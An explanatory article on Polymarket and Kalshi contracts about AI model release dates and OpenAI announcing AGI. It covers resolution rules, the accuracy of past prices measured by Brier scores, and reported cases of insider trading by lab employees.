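# Polymarket markets on AI model release dates and lab announcements

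## What do these markets ask, and who decides the answer?

Polymarket is a prediction market, a website where people buy and sell claims on whether future events will happen. Shayne Coplan founded it in 2020. Traders pay in a cryptocurrency pegged to the US dollar, and their trades are recorded under pseudonyms on a public blockchain. The 2024 US presidential election made the site famous, but it also lists many markets on the AI industry. Traders can bet on when a laboratory will release its next model, which company will have the best model at the end of the month, or whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, will announce that it has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), very roughly an AI system as smart as a person.

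### What a contract pays

People trade contracts, also called shares. A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens, a No share pays $1 if it doesn't, and the losing share pays nothing. On Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025), for example, a Yes share cost 14 cents, and the page gave the chance of the event as 14%.

The price of a Yes share reflects how likely traders think the event is. If a trader thinks the chance is 20%, a Yes share is worth 20 cents to her on average, so she buys at 14 cents and pushes the price up. A trader who puts the chance at 5% values a No share at 95 cents, so he buys one at 86 cents and pushes the Yes price down. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, and traders call it the implied probability. They can also sell before the outcome is known. A trader who buys Yes at 14 cents and sells at 30 makes money even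 if OpenAI never announces anything.

This reading assumes that the market has enough money in it that one person can't shift the price alone, and that traders are willing to lock their money up. A No share bought for 86 cents in May earns 14 cents only when the market settles, which may be after New Year, and some people who are sure of the answer will find better uses for the cash.

One of the two forms of release-date market is the "released by" contract, which pays if the model is out on or before a deadline. A release that meets one deadline therefore meets every later one. In August 2026, Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?*, a tracking site's copy of a Polymarket event, showed Yes at 2 cents for 21 August, 11 cents for 31 August and 84 cents for 31 December. Subtracting each price from the next gives an implied 9% chance of a release in the last ten days of August and 73% from September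 to December. The December price can't fall far below the 31 August price, because a trader could then buy Yes on December and No on 31 August for less than a dollar in total and collect at least a dollar whatever OpenAI did.

A "released on" contract pays only if the model comes out on one named day or in one named week. For Gemini 3.0, a model from Google, Accrue's *What day will Gemini 3.0 be released?* lists eighteen such contracts: one for each day from 13 to 29 November 2025, and one for 30 November or later. Only one could pay, so their Yes prices should add up to about a dollar. The contract for 18 November won. It drew $9.3 million of the event's $13.5 million in volume, the total value of shares traded. If Google had released the model a day later, a "released by" contract for the end of the month would still have paid, but Yes shares on 18 November would have been worth nothing.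 The exact meaning of "released" therefore matters far more in "released on" markets.

### What counts as a release

The rules for the two models have nearly identical wording. Struct, a site that indexes Polymarket's trades, reproduces the rules for the contract on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 by 10 August 2025. In that contract, 1,481 traders generated about $3 million in volume.

The first requirement is that the general public can use the model. An open beta (a test version that anyone may try) is enough, and so is an open rolling waitlist, which anyone may join and from which the company admits people gradually. A closed beta, for testers whom the company picks, is not enough, and neither is any other private access. Eligibility therefore matters much more than the number of people who already have access, and a contract can pay out on the day a waitlist opens, even though most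 of the public can't use the model yet.

The GPT-5 and Gemini rules also require the company to publicly announce the model as open to the general public. A model that appeared in a menu without an announcement would not qualify. Polymarket later loosened this requirement. The rules in Struct's *When will GPT-5.6 be released?* also accept a model that is publicly accessible and explicitly labelled on OpenAI's official website, but they exclude labelling errors, placeholder text and version names with no usable model. These exclusions seem meant to guard against traders who search a company's web pages for the name of the next model.

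The model's name also matters. A product with "GPT-5" in its name counts, and the rules give "ChatGPT-5o" as an example, but GPT-4.5 does not count. For Google, a Gemini 3.0 Pro counts but another Gemini 2.5 does not. Under both sets of rules, a model with a different name also counts if it is recognised as a successor, as GPT-4 was to GPT-3. This protects holders of Yes shares if the company changes its numbering, but it is somewhat vague because the rules don't specify who must recognise the model as a successor.

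Official information from the company is the primary source for resolving these markets, and a consensus of credible reporting serves as a check on it. The two seldom conflict over a model release, since any reporter can open the app and see whether the model is available.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra is somewhat hard to judge under these clauses. The GPT-6 contract with a deadline of 30 September 2026, which Struct also lists, reused the GPT-5 wording with the numbers changed. OpenAI announced Astra on Thursday 3 September. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) described a release in phases, with businesses first. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026), the model would reach paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers "over the coming week". It began to reach Business and Pro customers a day after the announcement, according to *OpenAI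 releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026). Pro costs $100 or $200 a month. Subscribers to Plus, at $20 a month, were still waiting.

The name GPT-6 clearly qualifies, but the release date depends on how the access clause is read. There is a good case for 4 September, because from that day anyone with $100 to spend could subscribe and use the model, and the rules set no limit on price. A trader holding shares in 3 September could argue that OpenAI had by then promised the model to all its paying users within days and was letting them in by turns, which is very like a rolling waitlist. Someone else could argue for the day Plus customers got access, on the ground that people who pay $100 a month for a chatbot are not the general public. This last argument seems the weakest, because it adds a price limit that the rules don't contain. The rules don't clearly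 favor either of the first two dates. The choice doesn't affect the contract with the 30 September deadline, since every candidate date falls well before it, but it would decide a contract on a single day.

### Who settles a contract

Polymarket hands such questions to an outside procedure, the UMA optimistic oracle. An oracle, in blockchain jargon, is a way of getting a fact about the world into a program that can't look for itself. This one is "optimistic" because it takes an answer as correct unless somebody objects. It works like this:

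1. After the event, or after the deadline, someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. On the market about OpenAI and AGI, only accounts on an approved list may propose, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), a record of the market's rules and prices.
2. A waiting period follows. Anyone who thinks the answer wrong can dispute it by putting down a deposit too.
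3. If nobody does, the answer stands. That is the contract's resolution: winning shares pay $1, and the proposer takes the deposit back.
4. If the disagreement persists, the people who hold UMA's own token vote on the answer, and their votes count in proportion to their tokens.

The resolution procedure usually ends before a vote. The last trades in the GPT-5 market were at 99.8 or 99.9 cents. Sellers gave up a fraction of a cent per share to get their money early, and buyers saw almost no risk that the market would resolve the other way.

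When token holders vote, the facts are often undisputed. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a $59 million market on whether Polymarket would launch its own US platform before the end of 2025. In November the company quietly opened the platform to a small group of testers. Traders could agree on that and still disagree about whether the platform had gone "live", and in the first days of December the question went to the token holders. The rules for AI model markets include clauses about betas and waitlists, which would have settled this case because a platform open only to a small group of testers is in closed beta.

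### The contract on announcing AGI

The markets on OpenAI and AGI pay out if OpenAI or "an official representative" announces by the deadline that the company has built AGI. The primary source is official information from OpenAI or its representative, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used". The rules define neither AGI nor what counts as an announcement.

Polymarket first ran this rule with a deadline at the end of 2024. Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?* puts the volume at $907,000. OpenAI made no such announcement that year. On 28 October 2025, Polymarket opened a market with the same wording and a deadline of 31 December 2026. The Information reported that prices on Polymarket and its main rival, Kalshi, implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would make the announcement in 2026. The Polymarket price was 14% on 18 May, according to Orrery's *OpenAI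 announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), and 12% on 3 June, when ClearMarket counted $78,000 in volume, much less than in the 2024 market. Struct counted 504 traders in all.

Orrery recorded only $10 of trading on the May date in 24 hours. It put liquidity, the amount one can buy or sell without moving the price far, at $9,100, and warned that small orders could shift the probability. One person may have caused the drop from 14% to 12%.

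The two tracking sites also disagreed about how risky the wording was. Orrery labelled the risk of a contested resolution as low because it found no obvious warning signs in the market's metadata. ClearMarket gave the same rule a C because the rule names more than one source and doesn't say which prevails if they conflict. The sources did conflict, or nearly did, three months later.

At a press briefing before the Astra launch on 3 September, OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. He said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that we are now in the AGI era. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, a reference to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft,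 and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The briefing closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes all this from a report by Frederic Lardinois and sums up the answer as "yes-ish". Horne quotes another sentence from the briefing, the one that matters most for the Polymarket contract: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

A holder of Yes shares has a decent case for a payout. The rule requires an official representative, and the speaker was OpenAI's president, at the company's own briefing on its own model. The rule does not require a formal or written declaration. "We're there" means that AGI exists, and since the subject was Astra, it means that OpenAI made it. Some of the press took it that way. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports in its summary that OpenAI's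 president considers Astra to qualify as AGI.

The case for No starts with the words "for me personally". People speaking for a company don't usually begin that way, and Brockman had just been directly invited to make the declaration on OpenAI's behalf and hadn't done so. Announcing an "AGI era" is also a looser claim than saying somebody has created AGI, because it doesn't require identifying a particular system. OpenAI's own wording was weaker still. Ruberry reports the company as saying that Astra "meaningfully approximates" AGI, which presumably means it isn't AGI yet. Horne states outright that OpenAI isn't officially calling the model AGI. If reporters are divided like this, there is no consensus of credible reporting on which to apply the fallback clause.

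No has the stronger case, mainly because the rule gives priority to official information from OpenAI, and that information stopped short of a plain statement. Yes is still plausible because it rests on a natural reading of "official representative". A vote of token holders could depend on whether they give more weight to who was speaking or to the capacity in which he spoke. The window stays open until the end of 31 December 2026, and a plainer statement before then from Brockman or from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would meet the rule however the September remarks are read.

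Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, words its contracts more tightly than Polymarket. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet, lists two Kalshi markets on AGI. *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* has a one-sentence rule that requires OpenAI to announce that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the only source. The rule has no clause about representatives or press reports, so a president's personal opinion does not count. *When will any company achieve AGI?* is stricter. The company must explicitly state that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI" do not qualify, so "meaningfully approximates" would not either. The accepted sources are the company, the US securities regulator's database of filings and nineteen named news organisations. The rule does not define "officially", so traders could still dispute who speaks for a company, though they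 would have less room to do so.

For the two Kalshi markets, Solflare listed a 44% chance that OpenAI would make the announcement before 2030 and a 71% chance that some company would. If the two figures date from about the same time, the 27-point gap need not mean that traders expected another laboratory to reach the milestone first, because any company with enough press coverage can claim to have reached it.

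These contracts test only whether OpenAI announces AGI, so Yes would pay even if the announcement were widely derided, and No would pay if OpenAI built a system that every researcher accepted as AGI but kept quiet about it. A good forecast therefore needs a view on whether the announcement would suit OpenAI. While the agreement with Microsoft gave the term legal force, a declaration would have had consequences beyond publicity. Without that legal force, OpenAI has less to lose by declaring AGI, but also less reason to do so formally. Siegler thinks Brockman treats AGI as a marketing term. If so, the price is partly a forecast of OpenAI's marketing. The commentary on Polymarket's own page explained the 86% chance of No partly by OpenAI's habit of avoiding a declaration, which is relevant, and partly by what the models still couldn't do, such as learn continuously, which the contract doesn't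 test.

Public claims that AGI has arrived don't always rest on an agreed test. On Sunday 6 September, days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared on X that Astra was AGI. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) counts this as his third such declaration. In March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but his September post didn't mention that benchmark. His declarations don't count for the Polymarket contract because he doesn't represent OpenAI. Researchers often use a stricter standard, which requires an AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage turned that standard into ten tests, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. The economist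 Basil Halperin told Roytburg that by that standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI".

Halperin would instead look for signs of AGI in the real interest rate, which is what lenders earn after inflation. As a rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about a point to real rates, so if investors expected AI to bring growth near 10% a year, real rates would be rising toward 10% too. Astra hardly moved real rates. Halperin also pointed to work by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields tend to fall when a major model comes out, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average.

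## How well did the prices anticipate actual release dates?

The AGI contract is still open, but OpenAI and Google have released several models that Polymarket's traders had bet on, so we can compare the earlier prices with the actual launch dates. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In an example from Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025), a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

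### GPT-6 Astra

On 27 July 2026, 38 days before OpenAI announced Astra, Polymarket's prices implied a 15% chance that GPT-6 would be out by 21 August, about 35% by 31 August and 77% by 30 September. They therefore implied about a 20% chance of a release between 22 and 31 August, and about 42% in September.

| Interval | Implied chance | Chance per day |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July to 21 August | 15% | 0.6% |
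| 22 to 31 August | 20% | 2.0% |
| September | 42% | 1.4% |
| October or later, or never | 23% | – |

The launch on 3 September fell in the interval traders considered most likely. They leaned slightly early, though, because they gave late August a higher probability per day than September. The Brier score is 0.053 for the 77% price and 0.12 for the 35% price on a release by 31 August, a deadline OpenAI missed.

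Some of that success could come from knowing that a release was near without knowing the date. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) separates the two by comparing the market with a hypothetical forecaster who assigns the same probability to the event happening by the last deadline but knows nothing about timing. This forecaster therefore gives the event the same chance of happening each day if it hasn't happened yet. For GPT-6, the forecaster would have put 55% on a release by the end of August and 22% on September. In late July, traders put nearly twice as much on September, so they had some idea of the timing.

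Traders had been less confident earlier, and their confidence soon fell again. On 25 April a Yes share in the 30 September contract cost 57 cents, after falling 20.5 points in a week, according to Orrery. Struct recorded a purchase at 50 cents in May. On 7 August OpenAI said that it had slowed the release because it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical cyberattack abilities. The price soon stood at 43 cents, after falling 13.5 points in a day, according to Orrery. By 19 August it had recovered to 72%, and the price for a release by 15 September was 59%, according to *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒.

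The contract fell from 77% to 43% and recovered to 72% in little more than three weeks. Traders were sensible to lower the odds after the company said it had slowed the launch. The fall looks like a mistake in hindsight, and anyone who bought at 43 cents more than doubled their money, but one launch can't show that traders overreacted.

Very few people were setting these prices. According to Struct, only 202 traders had bought or sold the 30 September contract by about mid-June, for a total of about $10,000. The 15 September contract had even less trading. On 15 August, Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?* showed a price of 21 cents, or 21%, but total trading was only $10.64, and the best offers to buy and to sell were 20 cents apart. Four days later the price was 59%. The jump may not reflect anything OpenAI did, because the earlier price was based on too little trading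 to be much of a forecast.

A much lower early-July price for the 30 September deadline, 14%, has also circulated, but it probably belongs to an earlier deadline, since the 21 August contract stood at 15% on 27 July. The 30 September contract cost 50 cents in May, and 商傳媒 puts its July high at about 78%, so the price would have had to fall sharply and then rise more than fivefold within the month. That is possible in a market this thin, but less likely. If the 14% figure were correct, the early-July forecast would score 0.74, making it very poor rather than good.

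### Four earlier launches

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025. That week the price implied a 75% chance of release by Sunday 10 August, according to *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.063. Traders could draw on Sam Altman's comments about the model on a podcast and on X, and on leaks published in the press. The 10 August contract had $3 million in volume, far more than any GPT-6 contract had attracted by mid-August 2026. A contract for release by 5 August, a deadline OpenAI missed by two days, had another $872,000 in volume by Struct's count.

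For Gemini 3.0, which Google released on 18 November 2025, traders had the harder task of predicting the exact day. According to Accrue, the winning contract's last recorded move was a gain of 35.4 cents to a dollar, so its price had been about 65 cents. The contracts for 19 and 20 November lost 15.8 and 8.1 cents. Accrue doesn't say whether these moves took a day or a week, but the earlier prices they imply for all the contracts add up to about $1.06, which is close enough to a dollar to suggest that most of them date from about the same time. A price of 65% on the correct day scores 0.13 and is much more impressive than the same price on a deadline.

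Traders also put $16.4 million into the eight "released by" contracts on the same model listed in Accrue's *Gemini 3.0 released by...?*. Google missed the 15 October and 15 November deadlines. Struct counted $879,000 in trading on the first and $5 million from 3,810 traders on the second. A missed deadline is a failed forecast only if the Yes price was high beforehand. Trading volume doesn't show whether it was, because every Yes share has a No share on the other side.

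Traders can easily narrow down the day of the week. In *On what DAY will Gemini 3 be released?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, Bayesian (2025) advised another user to buy whichever Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday was cheapest. Google launched Gemini 3.0 on a Tuesday, and OpenAI launched GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 on Thursdays.

GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) put the chance of release by that day at 93%, up from 64% a week earlier. Four days later, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Launch* (Miller, 2026) gave the earlier price as 84%. A price of 64% gives a Brier score of 0.13, while 84% gives 0.03. The lower price seems more likely, because *Understanding the Market Impact of GPT-5.5 Release* (Miller, 2026) describes a jump from 61% to 86% on launch day. If the price had been 84% a week before, it would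 have had to fall to 61% by launch day, and none of the articles mentions such a fall.

The 93% price came after a leak from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so it is weak evidence of foresight. It also took only $930 to move the price five points, in a contract that had drawn about $75,000. The launch drew more money, with Value The Markets' *Market Insights on the Launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5* reporting $233,954 of trading in a day.

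The prices were most clearly wrong about GPT-5.6. Around the start of May, a Yes share in Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by June 30, 2026?* cost 68 cents. The price later reached 85%, and another page with the same title shows 93.5%, with $97,000 in volume. That page labels the market as settled on 10 June, which can't be right, because on 23 June people were still paying 47 cents for a share in Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by July 10, 2026?*. Around 1 July they were also still trading Orrery's *Will GPT-5.6 be released on July 9, 2026?*, at 13 cents. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July. It had therefore missed the June deadline, and Yes shares in the June market paid nothing under the rules. A price of 85% scores 0.72 and 93.5% scores 0.87.

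Traders correctly expected OpenAI to release the model soon, but they were badly wrong about the earlier deadline, which it missed by nine days. By 23 June they had also grown doubtful about the next deadline, which OpenAI met with a day to spare.

Also on 23 June, Polymarket opened contracts on single days, listed in *GPT-5.6 released on...?*. The prices for the days up to 10 July added up to about 180%, although the "released by" contract for the whole period was priced at 47%. Most of the July contracts had $41 of trading, and prices like these are just the first offers someone left on the page.

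The table gives the prices with their distance from the launch.

| Model and launch | Contract | Price | When | Paid | Brier score | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | by 10 August | 75% | launch week | Yes | 0.063 | $3 million |
| Gemini 3.0, 18 November 2025 | on 18 November | about 65% | before the final jump | Yes | 0.13 | $9.3 million |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | by 23 April | 64% or 84% | 7 days before | Yes | 0.13 or 0.03 | $75,000 by launch day |
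| GPT-5.6, 9 July 2026 | by 30 June | 68% | about 10 weeks before | No | 0.46 | – |
| GPT-5.6 | by 30 June | 93.5% | date uncertain | No | 0.87 | $97,000 |
| GPT-5.6 | by 10 July | 47% | 16 days before | Yes | 0.28 | – |
| GPT-6, 3 September 2026 | by 31 August | 35% | 38 days before | No | 0.12 | – |
| GPT-6 | by 30 September | 77% | 38 days before | Yes | 0.053 | – |
| GPT-6 | by 30 September | 43% | 3 to 4 weeks before | Yes | 0.32 | $7,800 in a day |
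| GPT-6 | by 30 September | 72% | 15 days before | Yes | 0.078 | – |
| GPT-6 | by 15 September | 59% | 15 days before | Yes | 0.17 | – |

### Why these are five tests and not eleven

The table has eleven rows but covers only five launches. OpenAI's decision to release Astra on 3 September settled the contracts for 15 September, 30 September and 31 December together. If OpenAI had released it three days earlier, the 35% for 31 August would have scored 0.42 instead of 0.12, with no difference in the traders' skill. Gemini 3.0 is a more extreme case, with 26 contracts and almost $30 million depending on one decision by Google. Prices for the same contract on different days aren't separate tests either.

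Five launches are too few to conclude much. The prices used here, one per launch, are 75% for GPT-5, 65% for Gemini 3.0, 64% for GPT-5.5, 93.5% for GPT-5.6 and the late-July 77% for GPT-6. Their average Brier score is 0.25, no better than forecasting 50% every time. Without GPT-5.6, it is 0.09. The choice of prices also matters, because they come from different lengths of time before the outcome, and writers tend to quote a price when it has just jumped before a launch. That probably makes the market look more accurate than it was.

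Larger studies have the same problem. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis on 188,509 Polymarket markets, grouped contracts by event to estimate its margins of error. Two of its findings about particular time horizons were then no longer statistically significant. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) found that grouping by event can reverse a result. Shares bought below 10 cents lost 6.3% on average when every contract counted equally, but gained 4.1% when every event counted equally.

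### "Over 90% accurate" and calibration

Polymarket's best-known accuracy figure comes from a dashboard by the data scientist Alex McCullough. CoinDesk's *Polymarket is 90% Accurate in Predicting World Events* (2025) reports that the dashboard rates the site 90% accurate a month before the outcome and 94% accurate four hours before. A contract counts as correct if it traded above 50 cents and resolved Yes, or below 50 cents and resolved No.

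A trader can score well on this accuracy measure without knowing anything about release dates. For example, a trader with no idea when Google would release Gemini 3.0 could price all eighteen single-day contracts at 5.6 cents. Seventeen of them would resolve No, so the trader would be 94% accurate. McCullough left out extreme prices, which removes cases like this one, but many other contracts are easy to predict as No. Fan and colleagues found that 74% of the Yes/No markets that had settled on Polymarket by September 2026 ended in No.

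Calibration requires that about 70% of the events priced at 70% happen. If all of them happened, the favourites would have a perfect record, but the prices would still be wrong because they should have been near 100%. Calibrated prices can also be almost useless. A trader who knew nothing about Gemini's release date and priced eighteen contracts equally would be perfectly calibrated, since one in eighteen pays. The Brier score is a better guide than calibration or the favourites' record alone because it penalises both wrong frequencies and vague forecasts.

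Calibration is decent on Polymarket as a whole. The Princeton thesis found that its prices had a Brier score about 40% better than the simple base rate. The main flaw was that prices sat too close to 50%, so unlikely events cost too much and likely ones too little. Correcting for this only moves a price of 80% to about 82%, ignoring any general tilt toward Yes or No. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) found the same pattern in 353 million trades on Polymarket and Kalshi, and it was stronger when the outcome was further away in time. In Kalshi's political markets, a price of 70 cents one week before the end corresponded to a probability of about 83%.

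More evidence is needed before applying this correction to model releases. It would have raised the 93.5% probability for GPT-5.6 to about 95%, increasing the error. McCullough's results suggest lowering the probabilities of likely events instead, since CoinDesk reports that Polymarket tends to overestimate the chance that events happen, partly because of herd behaviour and low liquidity. Le groups technology launches with celebrity events and meme markets under "Other" and gives no separate result for them.

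Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's Tech category contains 3,656 settled contracts. Counting every contract equally, buyers of Tech shares below 10 cents lost 20.7%, while buyers at 90 cents or more gained 0.8%. Weighting by money spent gives a similar loss on the cheap shares, 18.9%, but the margin of error includes a small gain. These results give some reason to think that a surprise release trading at 5 cents is overpriced. But the category covers all of technology, and its contracts come in groups of about four per event. No comparable figure exists for AI release dates alone.

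### Other platforms

Comparisons between markets on the same launch are rare. In mid-August, when GPT-6 was at 59% on Polymarket for release by 15 September, traders on Myriad, a smaller prediction market, put 39% on the week from 31 August to 6 September, according to 商傳媒. GPT-6 was released that week. Polymarket's late-July prices had implied only about an 8% chance of release in the first six days of September, assuming the probability was spread evenly over the month. But Myriad's traders had three more weeks of news, so this doesn't show that they were better forecasters, and the two markets' mid-August prices are compatible.

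At the start of November, Manifold's traders gave Gemini 3.0 a 3% or 4% chance of release on each of 4, 5 and 6 November. It wasn't released on any of those days, but with prices that low, the misses don't count against the traders. Manifold's market also counted a release to only some of the public, so it could have resolved to a different date from Polymarket's.

Platform-wide scores are even harder to compare. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) gives Hypermind a skill score of 45.6%, while the thesis gives Polymarket 39.8%. But Hypermind published that report about itself, and its 1,141 markets covered different questions, so the scores may not be comparable because a site can raise its score by listing easier questions.

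### Knowing that a model is coming and knowing when

The GPT-5.6 miss fits a pattern that Fan and colleagues found in markets on geopolitical conflicts. They analyzed the prices for all the deadlines on a question together, as in the GPT-6 calculation above, and estimated that only about an eighth of the information in the prices was about when an event would happen, while the rest was about whether it would. A week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, traders put the chance of a strike at 75% by the end of the year but only 20% by 28 February.

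How far this carries over to AI models depends on whether a launch is more like a scheduled event or an unscheduled one. For 193 unscheduled conflict events, the most heavily traded contract was at 50% or higher one day before the first reports in only 56% of cases. For 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates everyone knew, the most heavily traded contract was right every time. A model launch resembles both kinds of event. The lab chooses a date in advance, as a central bank does, but usually keeps it secret, so most traders have to infer it from leaks, hints and the day of the week.

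## How much of the accuracy came from inside information?

The managers who choose a launch date, the engineers who prepare the servers and the marketing staff who write the announcement presumably know the date at least a few days ahead. Some outsiders also hear early, such as the reporters who attended OpenAI's briefing before the Astra launch. Any of these people could trade on Polymarket through a wallet, a blockchain account that doesn't show its owner's name.

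Inside information about a release date is also easier to profit from with a contract on that date than with the company's shares. A Google employee who knows that Gemini is coming out on Tuesday still has to guess how investors will react if they buy shares, but a Polymarket contract on a Tuesday release pays a dollar regardless of the reaction.

### What an insider earns, and who pays

Suppose OpenAI plans a launch for Thursday, and other traders are offering 10,000 Yes shares in the Thursday contract at 30 cents, 10,000 at 40 cents and 10,000 at 50 cents. An employee who knows the plan buys them all for $12,000. On Thursday the shares pay $30,000, a profit of $18,000 before any fees.

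That profit comes from the people on the other side. If they bought No in every trade, they paid the remaining 70, 60 and 50 cents a share, or $18,000 in all, and they lose all of it. A seller who already owned Yes shares may not lose money overall, but received 50 cents or less for each share that would have paid a dollar.

Meanwhile the price has risen from 30 cents to at least 50, which gives everyone watching a better forecast and lowers the Brier score from 0.49 to 0.25 or less. To avoid notice, the employee may buy in small lots or from several wallets. The number of shares on offer also limits the profit, so an insider could have made very little in a market as thin as the mid-August one on GPT-6.

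### The evidence from OpenAI's launches

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee over activity on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the story at length. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, told staff that the employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". This is the best evidence about OpenAI markets, because the company investigated a person it could identify and could tell what was confidential. But OpenAI didn't disclose the employee's name or the trades, which may not have been about a release date and may have been too small to affect a price.

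The Information found a more ambiguous case in December 2025. Over about a week, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new large language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. The timing is suspicious, but someone who had read a good leak would have made the same bet.

Unusual Whales, a financial data platform, searched more widely and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. The positions included bets on the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser. In the 40 hours before the browser launched, 13 wallets with no trading history bet $309,486 on the right outcome. Matt Saincome, the chief executive of Unusual Whales, told Wired that so many new wallets making the same bet at once raised the question of whether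 the secret was getting out.

Unusual Whales looked at the age of each account, its trading history and the size of the bet, among other factors. An employee hiding from an employer would probably open a new wallet and place one large bet, but so would a newcomer who had just seen a leak. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, someone with a new wallet bet that he would return, won over $16,000 and never traded from it again. The bettor could have been an insider, or someone who followed the public fight and guessed right.

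Searching for winners also turns up lucky traders. If 1,000 new wallets had each picked one of the eighteen Gemini 3.0 contracts at random, about 56 would have picked the right one, and all 56 would look well informed afterwards. The figures for the browser launch don't include the number of new wallets that made large bets on the wrong outcome in the same 40 hours. If there were hardly any, luck is a poor explanation for the $309,486, but a leak is still possible. The thirteen wallets could also belong to one person.

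### What the prices suggest

Prices were not always nearly right by the last day, though they should have been if well-funded insiders had traded before every launch. The GPT-5.5 market stood at 61% before it jumped on launch day, and $930 could move its price five points. At that rate, someone who knew the date could have pushed the price above 90% for less than $6,000.

The GPT-5.6 market is even harder to reconcile with widespread insider trading. When Yes shares for 30 June cost 93.5 cents, No shares cost 6.5 cents, so an employee who knew that OpenAI would miss the deadline could have made about fifteen times their money. Some employees may have bought No later and helped to bring the Yes price down. Or OpenAI itself may still have expected to release the model in June, in which case an employee who traded on that plan would have lost money.

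Inside information is less useful further from a launch because plans change. The 77% price for GPT-6 in late July came before OpenAI said it had slowed the release. An insider might have known then that the model was nearly ready, but probably not that it would come out on 3 September. Inside information therefore probably improved accuracy most in the last few days before a launch, and for contracts on a single day. The evidence isn't enough to estimate its share of the accuracy. That would require separating the price rises before the first public leak of each date from those after it.

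### AlphaRaccoon

Among the launches with usable prices, inside information most plausibly mattered for Gemini 3.0. An account called AlphaRaccoon made over $150,000 by picking the exact release day, according to Gizmodo. Whether the account improved the forecast depends on when it bought. At 20 cents a share, it would have needed to stake $37,500 to make that profit, and other traders would have learned something new from its purchases. At 65 cents, it would have needed about $280,000, but the market would already have favoured the right day. Gizmodo describes the bet as much less lopsided than the account's later ones, which suggests it didn't buy at very long odds. Either stake would be small compared with the contract's $9.3 million in volume.

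About two weeks after the Gemini launch, the account made far more money on Google's Year in Search, the company's annual list of its top searches. It was right in 22 of 23 markets, and other traders publicly accused its owner of working at Google.

On 27 May 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed a complaint charging Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer who lives in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he ran the account. He risked $2,754,092 between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million, according to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

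The charges don't appear to cover the release-date bet, even though Google released Gemini 3.0 in the middle of that period. According to *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), the law firm Debevoise's summary of the complaint, the whole $2.75 million went on 25 Year in Search outcomes. The summary mentions no Gemini trade. The release-date bet is a suspicious trade by the same account, but prosecutors haven't tied it to any confidential launch plan.

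The search bets show what prosecutors think an informed trader can do. On 27 November, about three hours after allegedly opening Google's internal data, Spagnuolo bet at odds of about 18% that the singer d4vd would be among the five most-searched people, according to the legal site LexBlog. Each dollar staked at those odds returned about $5.50. He also bet $937,688 that Bianca Censori, Kanye West's wife, would not come first, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A Google engineer is facing federal charges*. The average implied probability was about 85%, which must have been the price of No, because if No had cost 15 cents, the bet would have made over $5 million. At 85 cents it made about $165,000, by backing what most traders already believed.

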